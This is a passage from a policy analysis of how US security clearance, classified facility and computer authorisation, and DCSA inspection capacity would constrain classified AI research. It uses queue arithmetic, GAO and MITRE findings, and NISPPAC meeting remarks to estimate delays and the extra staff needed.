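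Spreading out the applications would help less than expected. When weekly arrivals, *A*, exceed *C*, the queue grows by *A* − *C* each week. In the middle row of the table, 540 ordinary cases arrive each week. Spreading the AI cases evenly over a year would add about 192 a week, so adjudicators would receive 732 cases a week and decide 600. After a year the queue would hold about 9,900 cases, and a new case would wait 115 days instead of 35.

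These delays are long compared with the time between AI model releases. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Fable 5.2 on November 9, 153 days later. At the September average, someone who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day Fable 5 came out would receive a decision in early February 2027, about three months after Fable 5.2. In the surge described above, the average researcher would wait about twice the time between those two releases.

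Each researcher would normally go through the clearance process only once. A laboratory would therefore lose time mainly at the start, unless it hired constantly and always had new people waiting. Researchers waiting for clearance could do unclassified work if the laboratory had enough of it that was separate from the classified project.

### What could shorten the wait

DCSA could put AI researchers at the front of the queue, but this would not add capacity. If all 10,000 went first, other applicants, including engineers working on submarines and satellites, would wait up to 88 to 175 days longer. Prioritizing only the 1,000 researchers who most needed access, such as those handling a classified model's weights, would delay everyone else by nine to 18 days.

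Moving adjudicators from other work could do more. DCSA made 668,000 adjudicative decisions of all kinds in one year, according to The Cipher Brief's *A background check logjam is a national security problem*, which appears to date from 2024. The surge would equal only 1.5 percent of that. Many of those decisions were probably simpler than a Top Secret case, and DCSA would need enough people trained to judge foreign influence. But the comparison suggests that DCSA could avoid a long delay if it plans for the surge before the applications arrive.

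The government could also run the work through the Department of Energy, which adjudicates its own contractors' cases. ISOO's *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026* (2026), from the office that oversees the contractor system, gives figures for both Energy and DCSA for the last quarter of 2025. Excluding the slowest 10 percent of cases, Energy's contractors waited 141 days for Top Secret-level clearances, while DCSA's waited 227. Adjudication took 29 days at Energy and 68 at DCSA.

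That might suit the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, but the department would have its own capacity problem. It reported about 9,300 first-time Top Secret-level decisions on contractors in 2025, and another 10,000 would more than double that number.

Interim access could save more time per person. Thirteen agencies made more than 144,000 favourable preliminary decisions in 2025, and the Performance Accountability Council estimates that these let people start work an average of 132 days sooner. That average includes many jobs that involve no classified information, so it is only a rough guide to the time an interim clearance would save.

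Officials decide whether to grant interim access based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. They are less likely to consider a form clean if the researcher has close foreign ties. Interim access is also riskier in AI than in some other fields. If officials later refuse the clearance, they can withdraw access to documents, but the researcher will still remember the training methods.

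AI may speed up the checks. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a DCSA official describes having AI make "little tiny decisions" and then pass the results to a person. This could help a great deal with gathering and sorting records. But even if AI cut the investigation to one day, a Top Secret case would still take 147 days at September's averages, because initiation and adjudication take up the rest.

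Automation has already sped up some adjudications. In 2025, 34 agencies used a system called eVetting to make more than 102,000 favourable decisions, saving an estimated 4.2 million days, or about 41 days per case. The system handles the less complex cases, so it may exclude many AI researchers. They could still benefit if it gave human adjudicators more time for difficult cases.

In its strategic plan, DCSA promises to keep "human-derived decisions" and to prove the quality of its faster vetting. That proof matters because a quick investigation that missed a researcher's tie to a foreign intelligence service would defeat the purpose of the clearance.

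Even after researchers receive a clearance, an agency must approve them for intelligence about sources and methods and brief them on the rules before they can use it. Jeff Spinnanger of the Defense Department told the March meeting that an Air Force pilot program had cut processing times for this step by 60 to 80 percent and was recovering about $100 million a year in lost working time.

Spinnanger promised to argue for extending the pilot to other parts of the military. At the same meeting, contractors complained that the military departments had made no progress for more than a year on letting more companies give the briefings themselves. Extending the pilot would be especially useful if laboratories moved their staff into SCIFs, but it would not shorten the 243 days that come first.

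## Can AI research be done inside approved rooms and on classified computers?

Yes, and some already is. Los Alamos National Laboratory runs OpenAI's reasoning models on a supercomputer for national security research. How long a new contractor has to wait depends mostly on the kind of classified information involved. A contractor doing Secret-level work may be able to approve its own room and get a computer system authorised within months, but setting up for intelligence work that requires a SCIF can take about four years. In either case, researchers would find it harder to download code, update software and use AI agents that run on outside servers.

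### The rooms

The NISPOM rule allows contractors to store classified material in a government-approved safe, a vault or an open storage area. An open storage area is a room built to federal standards where staff can leave classified material out overnight. The rule also defines a "closed area" for material that is too large for a safe or has to stay in place to be useful, such as a rack of processors holding classified data.

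A contractor needs its security agency's approval before installing an alarm. The alarm must cover doors, accessible windows and an intruder's likely path, and it must be on whenever no cleared person is in the area. People with Secret clearances monitor it, and guards must respond within the time limit in 80 percent of cases. If the room has a raised floor, as many data centres do for cables and cooling, the contractor needs procedures to make sure nobody has tampered with the structure. Staff check at the end of each day that they have locked everything away. Anyone entering or leaving may have their belongings searched.

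Top Secret material needs more record-keeping. Contractors must take an inventory every year, number each item and have two people carry out any destruction. These requirements could be impractical for AI, because one training run may save thousands of checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages. But the rule lets a contractor show that files on an authorised system do not need individual numbers.

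SCIFs follow a separate, stricter standard, Intelligence Community Directive 705. Some also need TEMPEST protection, which guards against spies picking up stray electronic signals from equipment. The Defense Intelligence Agency accredits SCIFs for the Defense Department, and contractors told MITRE that the agency's regional offices ask for different evidence. One company submitted the same documents as another site but waited three times as long.

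Contractors also doubt that TEMPEST work is the best use of their security budgets. At the March 2026 meeting of the NISP advisory committee, industry member Christopher Stolkey said that security chiefs given an extra million dollars would probably spend it on insider threats, cyber defence and supply chains. According to the ISOO transcript, he complained that a new government tool for assessing TEMPEST risk seemed to be rating everything as high risk. The choice of where to spend matters for AI companies because their most valuable secrets are files that an employee or hacker could copy even from a shielded room.

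### The computers

A contractor cannot put classified information on a computer system until its security agency has authorised that system. The rule divides the process into seven steps:

1. Prepare the organisation to manage security risks.
2. Categorise the system by how much harm a failure would cause.
3. Select security controls to match.
4. Install the controls and document how they work.
5. Test them and certify the results to the security agency.
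6. Obtain the agency's authorisation.
7. Monitor the system and report changes.

The contractor records all this in a system security plan. It must also monitor what users do on the system, and inspect the system at least once a year.

The rule requires moderate protection for confidentiality and low protection for integrity (preventing tampering with data) unless the contract specifies more. That may be acceptable for a system that stores reports, but it is a poor starting point for training a model, because someone who alters the training data or weights could make the model fail in ways that are hard to notice. An agency that buys classified AI should probably specify a higher level of integrity protection in the contract.

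This part of the rule leaves the technical details to guidance that security agencies base on federal standards, and does not itself require contractors to disconnect from the internet. In practice, contractors' classified systems either stand alone or connect to closed government networks such as SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret information. CSIS notes that classified nuclear weapons systems are also on isolated networks, but warns that isolation does not make them immune to cyberattack.

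Responsibility for devices can also be confusing. Some contractors have portable kits that they can use to connect to SIPRNet at home but not inside their own companies' approved facilities. DCSA oversees those facilities but does not authorise the kits. Jeff Spinnanger of the Defense Department told the March meeting that this made no sense, because a contractor would have to leave a secure building and sit in a car to use the kit. He promised to resolve the problem before the committee's next meeting.

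### Why approval takes 64 days or 48 months

DCSA oversaw about 4,550 classified contractor systems in March 2026. Earlier counts were usually between 5,000 and 6,000, but DCSA and industry had since removed duplicate records, which probably explains much of the difference from GAO's figure of 5,500. People at the same meeting gave very different estimates of how long approval takes because they were describing different parts of the process. The table also includes MITRE's figure for sharing an existing SCIF.

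| Wait | What it covers | What to know about it |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days on average | DCSA's assessment and authorisation of a computer system | Starts only when DCSA has a correct package |
| 10 weeks on average | Approval to share an existing SCIF | Based on four companies; the longest reported wait was 52 weeks |
| 12 to 18 months | Accreditation of a secure facility | An industry complaint about SCIF and TEMPEST rules |
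| 48 months | Everything needed to begin work on SCIF-only intelligence | Spinnanger's estimate, counted from when the government defines its requirement |

The 64-day average is well within DCSA's 90-day limit. It excludes the time a contractor spends writing its security plan, correcting a package DCSA returned, and building the room. For some projects, including shared classified sites and faster SIPRNet connections, several other offices must approve the plans before DCSA can begin.

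So the whole process can be slow even when DCSA is quick. Spinnanger blamed the delay on approving the room and its computer systems one after the other. If the 48-month estimate held, a laboratory that started in December 2026 could begin work in December 2030. Aschenbrenner's proposal to move all AI research staff into SCIFs would therefore need much faster approvals or a large supply of existing rooms. MITRE reports that the Defense Department believes it already has enough SCIF space, but MITRE did not check this. Even if the department is right, the rooms may be in the wrong cities or belong to organisations that will not share them.

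Computer authorisations look easier to expand. DCSA authorised 548 systems between October 2025 and mid-March 2026, or about 1,200 a year at that pace. If 200 AI performers each needed one new system, they would add about 17 percent to its annual workload. But AI systems could take longer than average to assess, and DCSA was already behind at some sites. It extended 119 authorisations in the same period, which it does to keep work going when its staff cannot get to a site in time.

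### A classified AI project, step by step

Suppose a small company wins a contract to adapt an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, to the Navy's classified sonar recordings. The company has an approved room and an authorised computer system.

**Bringing in code and data.** The company's engineers depend on hundreds of open-source software packages, some of which depend on others. On an ordinary computer, one command installs them all. For an isolated system, someone has to download the packages elsewhere, scan them for malicious code and carry them in on approved media. If a package is missing, they have to repeat the process. The company can avoid most of these trips by copying a whole software library into the system and refreshing it on a schedule. Large public datasets are slow to copy but need to go in only once. Some commercial software must contact the seller's server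 to confirm its licence, which it can't do from an isolated system. Industry members asked for more guidance on this in March.

**Obtaining processors.** A few processors might fit in a converted office, but thousands need the power and cooling of a data centre. The company could build a data centre that meets the storage rules or rent space on a classified cloud. Cloud users may also need approval from whoever owns the information. MITRE considers this extra approval redundant when DCSA and the military's network agency have already authorised the cloud.

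Companies also take a risk if they buy equipment before officials have settled what is secret. One contractor told MITRE that its classification guide arrived six months after the contract award, and that "everything we designed had to be rebuilt". An AI company in that position might already have spent most of its budget on processors for the wrong kind of room.

**Patching and repairs.** The rule requires contractors to identify changes that affect security, because these may require a new authorisation. Drivers and training software for AI processors change often. If the security plan describes routine updates in advance, engineers may be able to install them without waiting for DCSA each time. Otherwise they may delay updates and leave known flaws unfixed. The company also cannot return a failed drive to its manufacturer while the drive holds classified data.

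An engineer who wants to copy an unclassified result to an ordinary computer needs an approved procedure for checking and transferring it. Even a short list of test scores may reveal how well the Navy can detect a certain submarine. The rule also requires a review before a contractor publishes unclassified information about a classified contract. Taken literally, this could cover a note explaining a software bug the team found during the project, which would discourage engineers from contributing fixes to the open-source projects they rely on.

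**Cleaning up a spill.** A spill happens when someone puts classified information on a system that is not approved for it. Spinnanger said most spills involve two systems at the same classification level, where one is not approved for that particular information. The contractor must have a cleanup plan ready, but the government owner of the data decides whether the contractor can wipe the drive or must destroy it. Solid-state drives are a particular source of dispute. Industry wants to keep usable drives until they wear out, and DCSA's newer guidance lists alternatives to destruction that contractors can request.

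AI storage systems can make a spill expensive because they split files across many drives to read them faster. If a stray file were split across 200 drives costing $1,500 each, destroying the drives would cost $300,000, not counting lost work. The company could limit the damage by giving each project its own storage, but that would require more equipment. Spinnanger asked industry for examples of spills in data centres, so the department apparently does not yet know the size of the problem.

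### The large machines that already exist

The best-known classified AI computing is at the nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on Venado, a machine with about 2,500 processors that each combine a conventional chip with a graphics chip. Lawrence Livermore has El Capitan, with roughly 44,000 processors that also combine the two functions. El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons, so its size is better evidence of what is possible in a secure facility than of how much classified AI research takes place there.

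These machines show that large-scale computing can be done on isolated systems. However, the leading AI companies train on clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips. The weapons laboratories also had guarded sites, cleared staff and decades of experience with supercomputers before they added language models, and a start-up would have none of these.

They also leave a lot of AI work outside the secure area. CSIS warns that training systems, data stores and shared cloud tools around the laboratories often run in less restricted places.

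### Bringing AI agents inside

AI agents now do much of the research at leading laboratories, including writing code and running experiments. Most researchers connect to them on the developer's servers, so a cleared researcher on an isolated system cannot use them unless a copy of the model runs on that system.

If agents do a quarter of the work on a project and need almost no human time, working without them makes the project take a third longer. If they do half the work, it takes twice as long. Real projects are less simple, because people have to check what agents produce and an experiment can take days whoever designs it. But the delay grows as agents improve, so a rule against using them that caused little delay in 2024 could cause a long one in 2027.

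The Pentagon and Los Alamos have shown that developers will put their models on classified systems for a large customer. A university group with a small contract has less bargaining power. A company like OpenAI or Anthropic would be unlikely to give the group its model weights, and the group might not have the processors to run them. The group could instead use an open-weight model or connect to a government-run service that offers the leading models on a classified network. The government service would be better for most contractors, provided that officials let them use it and it has enough capacity.

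Cleared staff could also get new models late. If a new model came out every five months, the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, and each needed a 64-day authorisation, cleared staff would spend about two of every five months using the older version. DCSA could avoid this by treating new weights as data that the system is already approved to run, as long as the software around them stayed the same. DCSA would still need someone to test whether the new model behaved safely with classified files.

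The computer rules are also written for human users. Users may not share passwords and are accountable for what they do on the system, so an AI agent should not use a researcher's login. It needs its own limited account, with a named person responsible for it. An agent can also produce hundreds of files in a night, and an employee would normally have to decide how to mark each one. The contractor could mark everything the agent writes at the system's highest level, but staff would then have to review a lot of over-classified work before any of it could leave the system.

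### Who may question a model trained on secrets?

Need-to-know is harder to apply to a model than to a document. Someone can decide who opens a document, but a model mixes what it has learned from thousands of them, and a user may get part of a restricted one by asking the right question.

Suppose a model learns from both submarine and satellite data. A cleared submarine engineer who isn't entitled to the satellite data could extract some of it by accident. A filter on the model's answers would help, but nobody can guarantee that it would catch every paraphrase. The contractor could instead admit only people entitled to all the training data, but that would exclude most of the people who would find the model useful.

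Training a separate model for each combination of restricted data would be safer but could quickly become unmanageable. Two kinds of data would require three models, one for each kind and one for both. In general, *n* kinds would require 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 models, so five kinds would require 31. Few contractors would need all 31, but even five would multiply the cost of training and testing.

A more practical approach is to train the model only on material that all its users may see, and to have a search tool retrieve other documents only if the person asking has permission to read them. This depends on accurate electronic labels, and MITRE found that classification markings often get lost or lose credibility when files move between systems. Poor labels could let the search tool show secrets to people who are not allowed to see them. The method also fails when the model has to learn a skill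 from restricted data, such as recognising a submarine from its sound.

A contractor also may not give one agency's classified information to another without permission, so a model trained on secrets from three agencies might need the consent of all three before a fourth could use it. If one of them later ended its contract and wanted its information back, the contractor could delete the files but could not reliably remove what the model had learned from them.

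### Sharing rooms instead of building them

Small firms could avoid many of these problems by renting space and computers that are already approved. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* proposes a pilot of this for small businesses, universities and companies new to defence. It cites a survey of more than 800 businesses in which 44 percent ranked access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government. Congress had already supported the idea in laws for fiscal years 2018 and 2022, but there had been little measurable progress.

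Section 874 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 set up a pilot, and by March 2026 DCSA had begun carrying out a plan for access to Secret-level systems at shared sites. The sites would store no data, and a single authorisation would cover connections to both existing networks and new classified clouds. A company using a shared site could be a non-possessing facility, which is cleared but keeps no classified material on its own premises.

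AI researchers who mainly write code, read documents and send jobs to a distant cluster could work in a rented room while the weights stayed on a classified cloud. This arrangement would be less useful to a team that needs to work with its own hardware, and the cloud would need enough processors for everyone.

Sharing sites also changes the risk of theft. In the earlier example of 50 sites, each with a 2 percent yearly risk of a breach, the chance of at least one breach in a year was about 64 percent. If the 50 performers shared five such sites, that chance would fall to just under 10 percent. But each breach could expose ten performers, so the average number exposed each year would stay at one. Sharing therefore helps most when all the performers hold the same secret, or when a specialist operator can protect a site better than they could.

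Existing SCIFs are hard to share, even though policy allows it. MITRE heard of one building where different military departments had sponsored nearly identical rooms, while other programmes nearby had no access to any of them. Rooms that had operated for years sometimes needed another review when a different department joined the work. Some cleared people could enter a shared room but could not get onto the network inside it. MITRE says commercial shared sites will fail unless departments accept each other's approvals.

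It also recommends listing approved rooms with spare capacity in a catalogue on JWICS, the government's Top Secret network. Officials could search the catalogue, but a start-up looking for its first classified workspace would not have access to it.

### Would shared services solve 70 percent of the problems?

The Defense Department has high hopes for shared services. Spinnanger told the meeting that they address "probably upwards of 70% of aspects" of the recommendations in MITRE's FAST study. In the official minutes, published by the National Archives, this became a statement that such services "will resolve up to 70%" of the issues. The new wording changes the claim, because addressing part of a recommendation may not resolve the problem behind it, and because 70 percent is now a maximum instead of a minimum.

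Neither version came with a calculation, and the stronger one is hard to believe given MITRE's own list of 74 challenges. Twelve concern foreign ownership, 11 concern how the department plans and writes contracts, six are mainly about clearing people or giving them access to intelligence, and three are about sensitive but unclassified information. Shared rooms and computers would do little about those 32. Even if they solved all the others, they would solve 57 percent of the list. They could still help a small AI company a great deal, because its biggest problem may be finding somewhere to do the work.

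A simpler improvement came in January 2026, when DCSA began letting contractors that follow its procedures approve their own open storage areas. Contractors had this power years ago, but many people thought it had ended when the wording disappeared from the NISPOM rule. DCSA now says government policy had allowed it all along. Stolkey reported that early results were very positive.

Self-approval could save an AI company weeks or months when it expands a Secret-level cluster into another room. It does not apply to SCIFs, and DCSA must still authorise the computers. The contractor also needs security staff who know the construction rules well, so established firms will probably benefit sooner than start-ups.

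### What secure space costs

The Federation of American Scientists says building a classified facility is "often cost-prohibitive" for small companies and universities, but gives no price. A single figure would be misleading for AI, because the facility could be anything from a room for ten people with laptops to a data centre that draws several megawatts.

The costs continue after construction. A contractor pays for alarm monitoring, guards, security staff and repairs, and new government standards can force it to rebuild. Stolkey described companies tearing out walls to meet TEMPEST requirements. Many have nowhere else to do classified work during construction. MITRE lists the mandatory replacement of some older approved safes as a high cost for what contractors see as a marginal gain in security.

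Waiting for accreditation could cost an AI company more than building the secure facility. Suppose a company buys $40 million of processors that lose a quarter of their value each year, then waits 15 months for its facility to be accredited. The processors will be worth about $28 million by the time it can use them for classified work. The company could use them for unclassified work in the meantime or order them later, but ordering later is risky when chips are scarce.

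The Federation's proposal lists its pilot's cost to the government as zero because private companies would build the sites and charge for using them. The government would probably still pay some of those charges through higher contract prices. But it could save money overall if ten contractors shared one well-used facility instead of each building one that stood half empty.

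## How often are cleared contractors inspected, and what do inspectors find?

DCSA completed 4,634 security reviews in fiscal year 2025. At that pace, it would review each of its roughly 12,500 cleared facilities every two years and eight months on average, although Defense Department policy calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. Inspectors mostly find lapses in procedures, training and record-keeping. If 500 new AI facilities held classified material, reviewing them all on schedule would take about 36 more field staff, or perhaps two or three times as many if AI sites took longer than average to inspect.

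### What happens in a security review

The chief of each DCSA field office plans each year which contractors to review. An industrial security representative, the contractor's regular inspector, carries out the review. If the contractor has classified computers, a cybersecurity specialist called an information system security professional may join. One representative can review a small company in a day if it stores nothing classified, while a large site needs a team and more time. DCSA does some reviews remotely.

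DCSA refined the process in 2021 so that inspectors follow a contractor's classified work from start to finish, looking for weak points. At a company adapting a model to Navy sonar recordings, for example, they might trace the work from the arrival of the recordings to the delivery of the finished weights, asking at each step who had access, where the files went and how staff marked them. They also check whether employees have had their security training and reported their foreign travel, and whether the company has a working programme to spot insider threats.

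Inspectors then give the contractor one of five ratings. DCSA calls its rating system "compliance-first", but it also considers the company's security culture, including whether managers support the security staff and employees understand the threats. The rating determines what happens next, according to GAO:

| Rating | Follow-up |
|---|---|
| Superior, commendable or satisfactory | The contractor and DCSA settle in writing how to fix vulnerabilities within 15 days, and lesser administrative findings within 30 |
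| Marginal | DCSA reviews the contractor's written response and completes a formal compliance review within 120 days |
| Unsatisfactory | The same, but DCSA must complete the compliance review within 30 days |

DCSA can invalidate a contractor's clearance if the contractor breaks the rules in a way that affects its ability to protect classified information. It can revoke the clearance if the contractor refuses or is unable to fix the problem, or has repeatedly failed to protect information. DCSA can also invalidate a clearance because of a change at the company, such as a new foreign owner, so inspections may have caused only some of the 24 invalidations in fiscal 2025. GAO does not report how many contractors received each rating, so it is hard to tell how strict the inspectors are.

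### How GAO studied the inspections

GAO's audit ran from October 2024 to April 2026. Auditors analysed DCSA's records on reviews, staff and spending, and interviewed officials and industry representatives. In April and May 2025 they held 12 focus groups with 80 regional staff, about a quarter of DCSA's regional workforce. Each of the four regions had one group of industrial security representatives, one of cybersecurity specialists and counterintelligence agents, and one of managers. GAO invited every manager and picked the other participants at random from a mix of more and less experienced staff.

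The focus groups are good evidence of what inspectors see on the job, but GAO counted a group as reporting a theme if even one participant raised it. Some answers were also predictable. All 12 groups said more staff would reduce risk, and in 11, participants generally preferred more colleagues to a better computer system. DCSA's records are stronger evidence of a staff shortage because they show how many reviews the agency missed.

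### How many reviews DCSA misses

DCSA almost stopped conducting security reviews in fiscal 2021 because of the pandemic and monitored contractors remotely instead. The number of reviews recovered over the next three years and then levelled off. The table combines GAO's figures for reviews, staff and spending; the fourth column shows reviews per field staff member.

| Fiscal year | Reviews completed | Field staff | Reviews per field employee | Spending on industrial security |
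|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49 | 319 | 0.2 | $109.4 million |
| 2022 | 2,775 | 310 | 9.0 | $103.7 million |
| 2023 | 3,618 | 294 | 12.3 | $102.8 million |
| 2024 | 4,692 | 293 | 16.0 | $139.0 million |
| 2025 | 4,634 | 329 | 14.1 | $163.2 million |

Facilities that possess classified material or have an approved remedy for foreign ownership are due a review every 12 months, and all others every 18 months. DCSA may bring a review forward or postpone it depending on the risk. In fiscal 2023, this baseline schedule required reviews at 9,611 of the 12,519 facilities.

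Officials have published several figures for how much of this work DCSA gets done, and they seem to disagree:

| Figure | Date | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 30 percent | June 2023 | The share of cleared industry that DCSA said it had the resources to oversee as required |
| 40 percent | June 2023 | The share of facilities covered, according to DCSA's assessment of its staffing needs |
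| About one-third | January 2024 | The share of required reviews that DCSA said it completed in fiscal 2023 |
| Less than 40 percent | April 2026 | The share of required inspections that DCSA conducts, according to GAO's online summary, which gives no year |

Much of the difference comes from using different denominators. The 3,618 reviews in fiscal 2023 were 38 percent of those required but covered only 29 percent of all facilities. GAO's "less than 40 percent" fits the first calculation, so it probably describes 2023. If the number of required reviews has stayed at about 9,611, DCSA completed 48 percent of them in fiscal 2025, which is a real improvement but still less than half.

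The gap between reviews also varies widely around its average of two years and eight months. DCSA tries to visit its riskiest sites more often, so others wait longer. Its 2024 guidance to field offices listed Secret-level facilities not reviewed for more than three years as a key risk.

Counting only security reviews understates DCSA's oversight, because its staff also advise contractors, investigate violations and check changes that companies report. One participant told GAO that most of their visits to contractors were not security reviews, and that these other visits were where they really managed risk.

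### What contractors report and inspectors find

DCSA handled 815 security violations in fiscal 2025. A violation is a failure to follow the NISPOM rule that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. Nearly 60 percent were data spills and 11.5 percent involved improper storage, according to ExecutiveGov. The rest included unauthorised disclosures, lost material and improper shipments. An AI researcher who pasted a Secret paragraph into a commercial chatbot would also cause a data spill.

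Contractors reported most of these violations themselves. The total is about one for every 15 facilities, but it may be low partly because companies can't report spills they don't notice. If DCSA inspected more often, the number of recorded violations might rise even as security improved.

By September 2025, contractors and DCSA had closed 576 of the 815 violations, taking 67 days on average. The other 239 had been open for an average of 101 days. GAO gives no figures for how long violations went unnoticed, which matters more than how long they took to close, because someone may copy the information before a violation is discovered.

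Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that someone could exploit to get at classified information, whether or not anyone has. Inspectors find them during security reviews. At the end of September 2025, 1,032 were still open:

| Type of vulnerability | Number open | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 231 | 22.4% | Flaws in security procedures or the insider threat programme |
| Training and briefings | 204 | 19.8% | Missing initial or refresher training |
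| Access to classified information | 162 | 15.7% | Poor access records or unsigned nondisclosure agreements |
| Reporting | 137 | 13.3% | Failure to report foreign travel or suspicious contacts |
| Information systems | 111 | 10.8% | Weak monitoring of classified computers or plans for handling spills |
| Ten other types | 187 | 18.1% | Poor storage of classified material or oversight of subcontractors |

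These are the problems that contractors had not yet fixed on one date, so the total found during the year was probably much higher. About 78 percent had been open for 90 days or less. Twenty had been open for at least 300 days, and one of those had been open for more than 1,000.

Information systems account for only about a ninth of the open vulnerabilities. This does not show that contractors' computers are mostly secure, because many contractors have no classified computers and a missing training record is much easier to find than a subtle network flaw. A single computer flaw could also do far more damage at an AI laboratory, where one set of weights may contain the result of years of work.

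Participants in six focus groups said that many insider threat programmes exist mainly on paper. One inspector asked a five-person company about its programme and was told, "Well, we look at each other and that's it." That may be reasonable for five people in one room, but it would not work for an AI laboratory where hundreds of people can start jobs on the same cluster. Six groups also said that poor self-inspections tend to predict real problems. Some contractors had clearly filled in the self-inspection form without checking anything.

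### What happens when a review is late

DCSA told GAO that for every year a review is delayed, inspectors find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. If a review on schedule would find four, a review one year late would find six to ten. If the same multiplier applied again, a review two years late would find nine to 25.

GAO does not explain how DCSA arrived at this range or whether the multiplier applies every year. DCSA also chooses which reviews to postpone. If it mostly postpones reviews at well-run sites, the effect of a delay could be larger than DCSA's figures. But if the late reviews are mostly at small companies with inexperienced security staff, those companies might have had more problems even if inspected on time.

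Inspectors in ten focus groups said long gaps between inspections lead to more vulnerabilities or more rule-breaking. One recalled returning to sites after the pandemic and finding that contractors had neglected software patches and updates. Another said a good security programme can collapse within a year if the company's security staff change. Both problems seem likely at a fast-growing AI start-up that updates its software weekly and gives the security job to whichever employee is available.

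On-site visits may matter more than paperwork. In eight focus groups, participants said on-site reviews were critical for finding problems, and one participant estimated that visits uncovered 90 percent of the departures from the rules. An inspector on a video call would find it harder to notice an unlocked server cabinet or an unauthorised laptop.

### The 436 posts that DCSA did not get

In June 2023 DCSA asked its supervisor, the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security, for more staff. It offered three options, which it called 100, 70 and 30 percent investment. The 100 percent option would have added 230 industrial security representatives, 164 cybersecurity specialists, 25 field office chiefs and 17 cybersecurity team leaders over several years. These 436 posts would have more than doubled the field staff of 294.

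The request was large but roughly in line with the workload. At the 2023 rate of 12.3 reviews per field employee, DCSA would have needed about 780 field employees to complete all 9,611 required reviews, 487 more than it had. At the faster 2025 rate, it would need about 680, or 353 more than it has now.

The under secretary's office had adopted none of the options by September 2025. Its officials told GAO that the request did not adequately show how it was connected to policy requirements and that they lacked the data to act on it. DCSA gained 76 industrial security staff in fiscal 2025, but 42 of them went to headquarters, partly to prepare for the ownership checks on unclassified contracts that Congress ordered in section 847. Field staff grew by only about 3 percent between 2021 and 2025.

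Spending rose much faster, by 59 percent between 2023 and 2025. Some of this paid for new posts and some for developing a replacement for the computer system DCSA uses to manage industrial security. DCSA spends $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year on vetting people, and officials said they had little freedom to move that money to inspections.

The old computer system also takes up inspectors' time. It is slow, often unavailable, and poorly connected to the system that holds records of contractors' classified computers, so cybersecurity specialists enter the same information twice. Some officials told GAO that this doubles or triples the specialists' work, and that recording a task can take longer than doing it. DCSA plans to spend about $163 million on the replacement and to introduce the part that handles inspections in fiscal 2028. Until then, an AI programme would add to the work inspectors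 have to do in the old system.

### The remote oversight centre

DCSA set up the National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center in 2019 to free its field staff to visit more complicated sites. The centre oversees about 5,000 facilities that keep no classified material on site and have no foreign ownership problem. These make up about 40 percent of all cleared facilities.

In June 2025 the centre had 11 government employees and 47 contractors, or one person for every 86 facilities. DCSA had also told it in 2024 to coordinate and carry out remote security reviews, without giving it more staff. Participants in all 12 focus groups criticised the centre, citing slow or generic replies to companies and poor compliance at the facilities it oversees. One inspector said that every facility they took over from the centre was a mess they had to fix before handing it back. Field staff may have too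 gloomy a view because they mostly see the facilities that need their help, but the centre's own leaders also said they were understaffed and struggled to measure results.

DCSA planned to raise the number of remote reviews from about 100 in fiscal 2025 to between 800 and 1,200 in fiscal 2026. A task force with eight people borrowed from the regions was to do most of this work. If those eight did all the reviews, each would complete 100 to 150 a year, compared with 14 for the average field employee. This may be possible because a company with nothing classified on site takes much less time to check. Doing 1,200 remote reviews would raise DCSA's yearly total by about a quarter, but inspectors would not visit any additional sites.

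The centre matters for AI because many small performers, such as university groups, might do their classified work at shared sites. DCSA would then, in principle, have less to inspect on campus. But the centre might rarely contact these groups, even though their members would know classified training methods and could discuss them anywhere.

### What has changed since April 2026

GAO asked the Defense Department for better tools to analyse regional trends, a plan for dealing with the shortage of inspectors, a full assessment of the remote centre, and more user involvement in designing the new computer system. The department agreed with all four recommendations, but all were still open in late October 2026.

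In August, the department sent GAO plans for carrying them out. According to GAO, the department had already merged two industrial security organisations under one layer of management and moved some DCSA employees into industrial security jobs, though GAO does not say how many. An independent analysis had also validated the remote centre's processes, and the department planned to set new performance measures for the centre by December 2026. The department expects to finish its plan for the staff shortage by the end of September 2027.

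DCSA announced in *An Important Update on our commitment to the Defense Industrial Base* (2026) that it has also dropped its Cogswell and Donnelly security awards to concentrate on its main work, including contractor oversight. This probably frees up only a little staff time.

The most important change may be longer intervals between reviews, which officials told GAO they were considering, particularly for facilities that hold nothing classified. The Defense Department sets the review schedule in a manual. In March 2026, Jeff Spinnanger told the NISP advisory committee that a revised version would go out for a month of comments, according to the National Archives minutes. In August, the department still listed the change as work to complete over the next year.

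Longer intervals between reviews could make DCSA's performance look much better without more inspections. If the department doubled both intervals, to 24 and 36 months, the number of required reviews would fall from 9,611 to about 4,800, and the reviews DCSA completed in 2025 would cover 96 percent of them. This could still be sensible if inspectors used the time they saved on riskier sites. But if DCSA's figures on late reviews are right, facilities that went longer between reviews would accumulate more vulnerabilities, even though their reviews would no longer count as late.

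Officials are also considering giving the Army, Navy and Air Force more of the work. There is some precedent, since the Air Force's version of DOD's *National Industrial Security Program* manual has rules for cleared facilities on its bases that it has formally kept under its own oversight. A military department may understand its own projects better than DCSA does, but it would need its own trained inspectors, and the departments told GAO that they have trouble seeing DCSA's records on the contractors they use. A laboratory working for both the Navy and the Air Force might also face two sets of inspectors who interpret the same rule differently. The government created the NISP in 1993 partly to end that kind of duplication.

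### Adding 500 AI facilities

If the government cleared 500 AI facilities that possess classified material, each would be due a review every 12 months. That would add 500 reviews a year, or 11 percent of the 2025 total. At 14.1 reviews per field employee, DCSA would need about 36 more people. If none of the 500 possessed classified material or had a foreign ownership remedy, each would be due a review every 18 months. That would add 333 reviews a year, or 7 percent, and require about 24 more people.

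The average of 14.1 includes many one-day reviews of small offices, so reviewing an AI site with classified computers would probably take longer. The table shows how many staff are needed for different review times.

| Time per AI review | Staff for 500 possessing facilities | Staff for 500 non-possessing facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the 2025 average | 36 | 24 |
| Twice the average | 71 | 47 |
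| Three times the average | 106 | 71 |

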